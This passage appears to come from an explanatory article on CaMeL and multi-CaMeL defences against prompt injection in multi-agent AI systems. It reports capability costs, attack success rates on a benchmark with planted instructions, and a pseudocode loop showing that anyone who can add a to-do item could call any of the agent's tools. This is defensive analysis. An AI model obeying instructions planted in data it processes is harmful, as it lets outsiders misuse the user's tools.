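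The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planner reads the instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output. The data travels separately, under variable names whose contents the planner can't read. The receiving agent therefore has to plan without access to the sending agent's findings.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss in capability on 112 tasks in which an orchestrator directs four specialist agents. The figures below are percentage-point reductions in the share of tasks completed.

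| | Average of five models | Average of the two strongest |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent | 21.6 | 13.4 |
| Extra cost of multi-CaMeL | 3.2 | 0.85 |

Most of the loss comes from making each agent plan in advance, and separating the messages adds little to it. Stronger models lose less, as Foerster and colleagues also expected. A reactive agent can look at a tool's output to see its format, but a CaMeL planner has to write code for the output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a description of the output format to every tool, so these results already include some help for the planners.

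On a separate benchmark with planted instructions, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. But GPT-5.5, one of the two strongest models, resisted all 949 attacks without either protection. In the tests, that model completed fewer tasks with the protection and had no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks designed to adapt to the model might succeed, which would make the guarantee more valuable than it appears from the benchmark.

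### Tasks that lose the most

Performance drops a lot on exploration tasks because the number of possible routes grows quickly with each click. In one of Foerster and colleagues' examples, a browser is open at drugs.com and the user asks to browse the natural products database. The site's search results contain no link with that name, so the agent has to open the section on drugs and medications, find the list of categories and choose natural products. Planners tended to leave the site and look for a different database that had been covered in their training. If each page has 50 links and the right route takes three clicks, there are 125,000 possible routes, far too many to plan for individually. A program can instead have a quarantined model pick the most promising link on each page, but then the text on the pages influences where the agent goes.

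Debugging has a similar problem after the first stage. The search through 1,024 versions was easy to plan because every answer had a known meaning. Once the developers know that version 513 introduced the bug, they have to find out why. An error message may point to a file that reads a setting, and the setting may have changed for a reason nobody had considered. A pipeline that finds, repairs and checks code has no step for printing a suspicious value halfway through, unless its author included one. Few studies measure this loss of capability directly, because the recent coding comparisons don't use the same current model for both a fixed pipeline and a reactive agent.

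Better planners can reduce both losses by preparing more useful branches. They can't help in the same way when the steps are written in the data, as on a to-do list, because the planner would have to read those steps before planning. Foerster and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit on any design that keeps the planner away from untrusted text.

A designer can get round the limit on paper:

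```
for item in first_20(todo_list)
    tool, arguments = quarantined_model(item)
    run(tool, arguments)
```

This program has a fixed loop and no branches, and it can carry out any errand the agent has a tool for. But as with the oblivious interpreter described earlier, its data determines what it does. Anyone who can add an item to the list can call any of the agent's tools, so the user again faces the risks of a reactive agent.

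The designer can restrict the tools to a few that do little harm, such as adding a calendar entry or saving a draft email for the user to send. If seven of ten errands fit those tools, the agent does those seven and the user does the other three.
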